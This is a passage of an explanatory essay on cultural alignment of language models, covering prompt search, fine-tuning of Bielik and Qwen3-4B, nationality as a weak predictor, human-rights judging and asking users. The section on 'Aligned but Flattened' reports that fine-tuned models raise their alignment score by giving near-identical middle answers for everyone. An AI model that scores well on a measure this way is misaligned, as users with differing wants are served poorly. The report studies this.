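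A search like this improves a prompt on whatever measure the developer chooses, which is a problem for happiness. One of the ten questions is about how happy the respondent is, so a prompt scores better if it matches how happy people in a country are, even if it is a poor guide to how happy they want to be.

A developer could instead run the same search on ratings of ideal feelings, at least for regions where psychologists have collected them.

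### Fine-tuning on local answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* identified the five demographic groups whose survey answers Bielik, a Polish model, matched worst. All five were American, and one was men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The researchers fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 of these groups' typical answers, none of them about religion, and then asked the model how important God was.

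The distance between Bielik's answers and those of the five groups fell by 16.8% on average, so some of what it learned in training carried over to a new topic. But for Chinese groups the distance rose by 50.2%. The five groups Bielik matched worst were all American before the training and all elderly Chinese after it. The training seems to have made Bielik's answers more religious for almost everybody, including people in a very secular country.

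The same procedure backfired on the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B, which matched its five Chinese target groups 13.9% worse after training on Chinese answers. The test used only one question, so the exact sizes of the changes matter less than the risk that correcting a model for one group will make it worse for another. A developer could keep a separate version for each country, but would then have to know which version each user needs.

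Models built for one language don't obviously solve the problem either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three, and none forecast local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. For India, the Hindi model Airavata gained 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. The Arabic model Jais moved away from Arab opinion (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved towards it (0.114). Jais is much smaller than the leading general models, so the comparison shows only that local data doesn't make up for the difference in general ability, and such data may still be useful.

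### How better scores can hide lost differences

A model can also score better on cultural alignment by ignoring culture. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had each model imitate other respondents, given details such as country, age, sex and education. For questions with ordered options, they compared any two answers like this:

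agreement = 1 − difference between the answers / (number of options − 1)

Alignment is the average agreement between the model and the person it is imitating. Diversity is the average disagreement between the model's answers for two people from different countries. Both are scored from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it also reduced diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. Diversity among real people is 37.9. One version of Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, meaning it gave practically the same answers whichever country the person came from, even though its alignment score rose.

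The diversity score compares people from different countries, but variety within countries must have shrunk too. On a typical question, people's answers covered 3.6 different options, while the fine-tuned models' answers covered between 1.1 and 1.7. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people answered "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models produced "not very much" every time.

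A made-up example shows why a model might learn to do this. Suppose 40% of people in a town want a very quiet week (1 on a five-point scale), 40% want a very busy one (5), and 20% want something in between (3). A model that always answers 3 gets an average agreement of 0.60. A model that gives the three answers in those same proportions, without knowing who wants what, gets 0.52. Always answering 3 scores higher even though only a fifth of people want that, and an assistant that planned everyone's week that way would disappoint the other four-fifths.

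Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without any American or Australian answers, and those flattened too, so the cause isn't simply that Western answers outweighed the rest. They tested only small models and one kind of fine-tuning. Preference training on local judgements may or may not do better.

### How little a nationality says about a person

Suppose a model knew the average ideal of every country exactly. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variation between people that group membership accounts for depends on *d*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations:

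share = d² / (d² + 4)

European Americans and East Asians differ by 0.32 standard deviations in how much they want excitement. That difference accounts for about 2.5% of the overall variation, and the rest is within each group. Using each group's exact average would therefore reduce a model's typical error in predicting this preference for an individual by just over 1%.

Adding more traits helps only to a limited extent. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites research in which details such as age, gender and education together accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks.

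Adapting to a user's country easily becomes stereotyping. A model that has learned that East Asians prefer calm might recommend a tea ceremony to a Korean student who wants to go dancing. Generalizing about East Asians also hides differences between countries, since South Koreans on average want excitement considerably more than Japanese people do. Jeripity Venkata suspected that models stereotype Japanese users, but the audit couldn't establish this.

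A single country label works even less well for migrants and minorities. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that manages people's physical and mental well-being, and described their ideal version of it.

| | European American | African American | Chinese |
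|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |

African Americans were close to European Americans on control but about halfway between the other two groups on connection. Ge and colleagues explain this with earlier research in which African Americans drew on both an independent and an interdependent view of the self, and the situation affected which was more prominent. An assistant told only that its user is American would not account for this. Similarly, someone who grew up in Seoul and works in Toronto may want lively evenings with friends and quiet ones with her parents, so a prompt that names only a country would not describe her.

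The differences in this study are much larger than those in ideal feelings. European Americans and Chinese participants differed by about 1.15 standard deviations in how much connection they wanted, so by the formula above, group membership accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Culture may therefore be a better guide to the kind of relationship people want with an assistant than to the feelings they want in life. The samples were small. The Chinese participants were younger and mostly men, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Participants were also describing imaginary products, and the researchers don't know whether the answers predict what people would enjoy using.

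### Local values and human rights

Some people also object to cultural adaptation because a model that moves towards local values may move towards local prejudices too. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* by giving World Values Survey questions to five older models.

To measure how WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) a model was, the study ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. It compared this ranking with five others, one for each WEIRD trait, using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, and the majority decided.

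The table averages the five correlations for each model and gives the share of answers that the judges flagged.

| Model | WEIRDness | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
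| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. These figures are the percentage-point gaps between GPT-4 and the two least WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5 was as WEIRD as GPT-4 but did no better than Qwen, and under the Southeast Asian charter it did worst of all. With only five models, this looks more like GPT-4 being unusually good than like a general trade-off.

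The judging is also too rough for differences this small. The verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if only about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 86% of the time. Some of the flagged answers didn't express a value. For example, the judges counted answers from GPT-4 and BLOOM as violations of political rights when they described opposition candidates as "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, even though describing an abuse doesn't mean approving of it.

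It is still reasonable to worry about training a model to match local opinion. Llama 3 and BLOOM gave answers agreeing that a man who can't father children is not a real man, and people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to agree too. Matching a model to opinion in those countries would train it to give such answers more often.

This problem mostly does not arise with preferences about which emotions to feel. The examples that Zhou and colleagues discuss concern gender, religion, elections and property, whereas a user's preference for calm over excitement does not take away anyone's rights. A developer can follow that preference without first deciding which culture is correct.

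One exception is when one person's ideal governs somebody else's life. A woman who wants a quiet life at home is stating a preference, but a husband who says she ought to be content with one is making a claim about her freedom. An assistant shouldn't treat the two alike just because both fit local values. Illness is another exception. Where people expect each other to bear sadness quietly, a model that adapts to that norm could discourage a depressed user from getting help.

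### Asking the user

One person may want excitement and another calm, even if they come from the same street. A model prompted only with their country would give them the same advice. Asking each of them "Would you like more excitement, more calm, or something else?" would show the difference.

The answer doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a guess from nationality. If it correlated at only .5 with what the person really wants, it would account for 25% of the variation between people, ten times as much as knowing whether they are European American or East Asian. Asking also works for migrants, and users can change their answer later.

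Asking users what they want has its own difficulties. They may not know, or may say what they think they ought to want. The wording of the question matters too, since people can want a calm life without wanting to feel calm. A question about the user's own feelings could overlook what matters to someone who mainly wants their family to be happy. Users would also find it tiresome to answer a questionnaire at the start of every conversation.

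Ge and colleagues' results suggest that the best way to ask users what they want may vary by culture. All three groups rated control over AI above the middle of the scale, which favours letting users decide. But 63% of the Chinese participants wanted an AI that acts spontaneously, compared with 25% of the European Americans, so some users may prefer an assistant that works out what they want without being told.

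An assistant could combine the two by stating its guess, such as "It sounds as if you want things to slow down", and letting the user correct it. None of these studies tested whether that leads to better advice than a country prompt does. Nationality could still inform the first guess, but judging by the figures for excitement, it should count for very little once the user has said anything about what they want.
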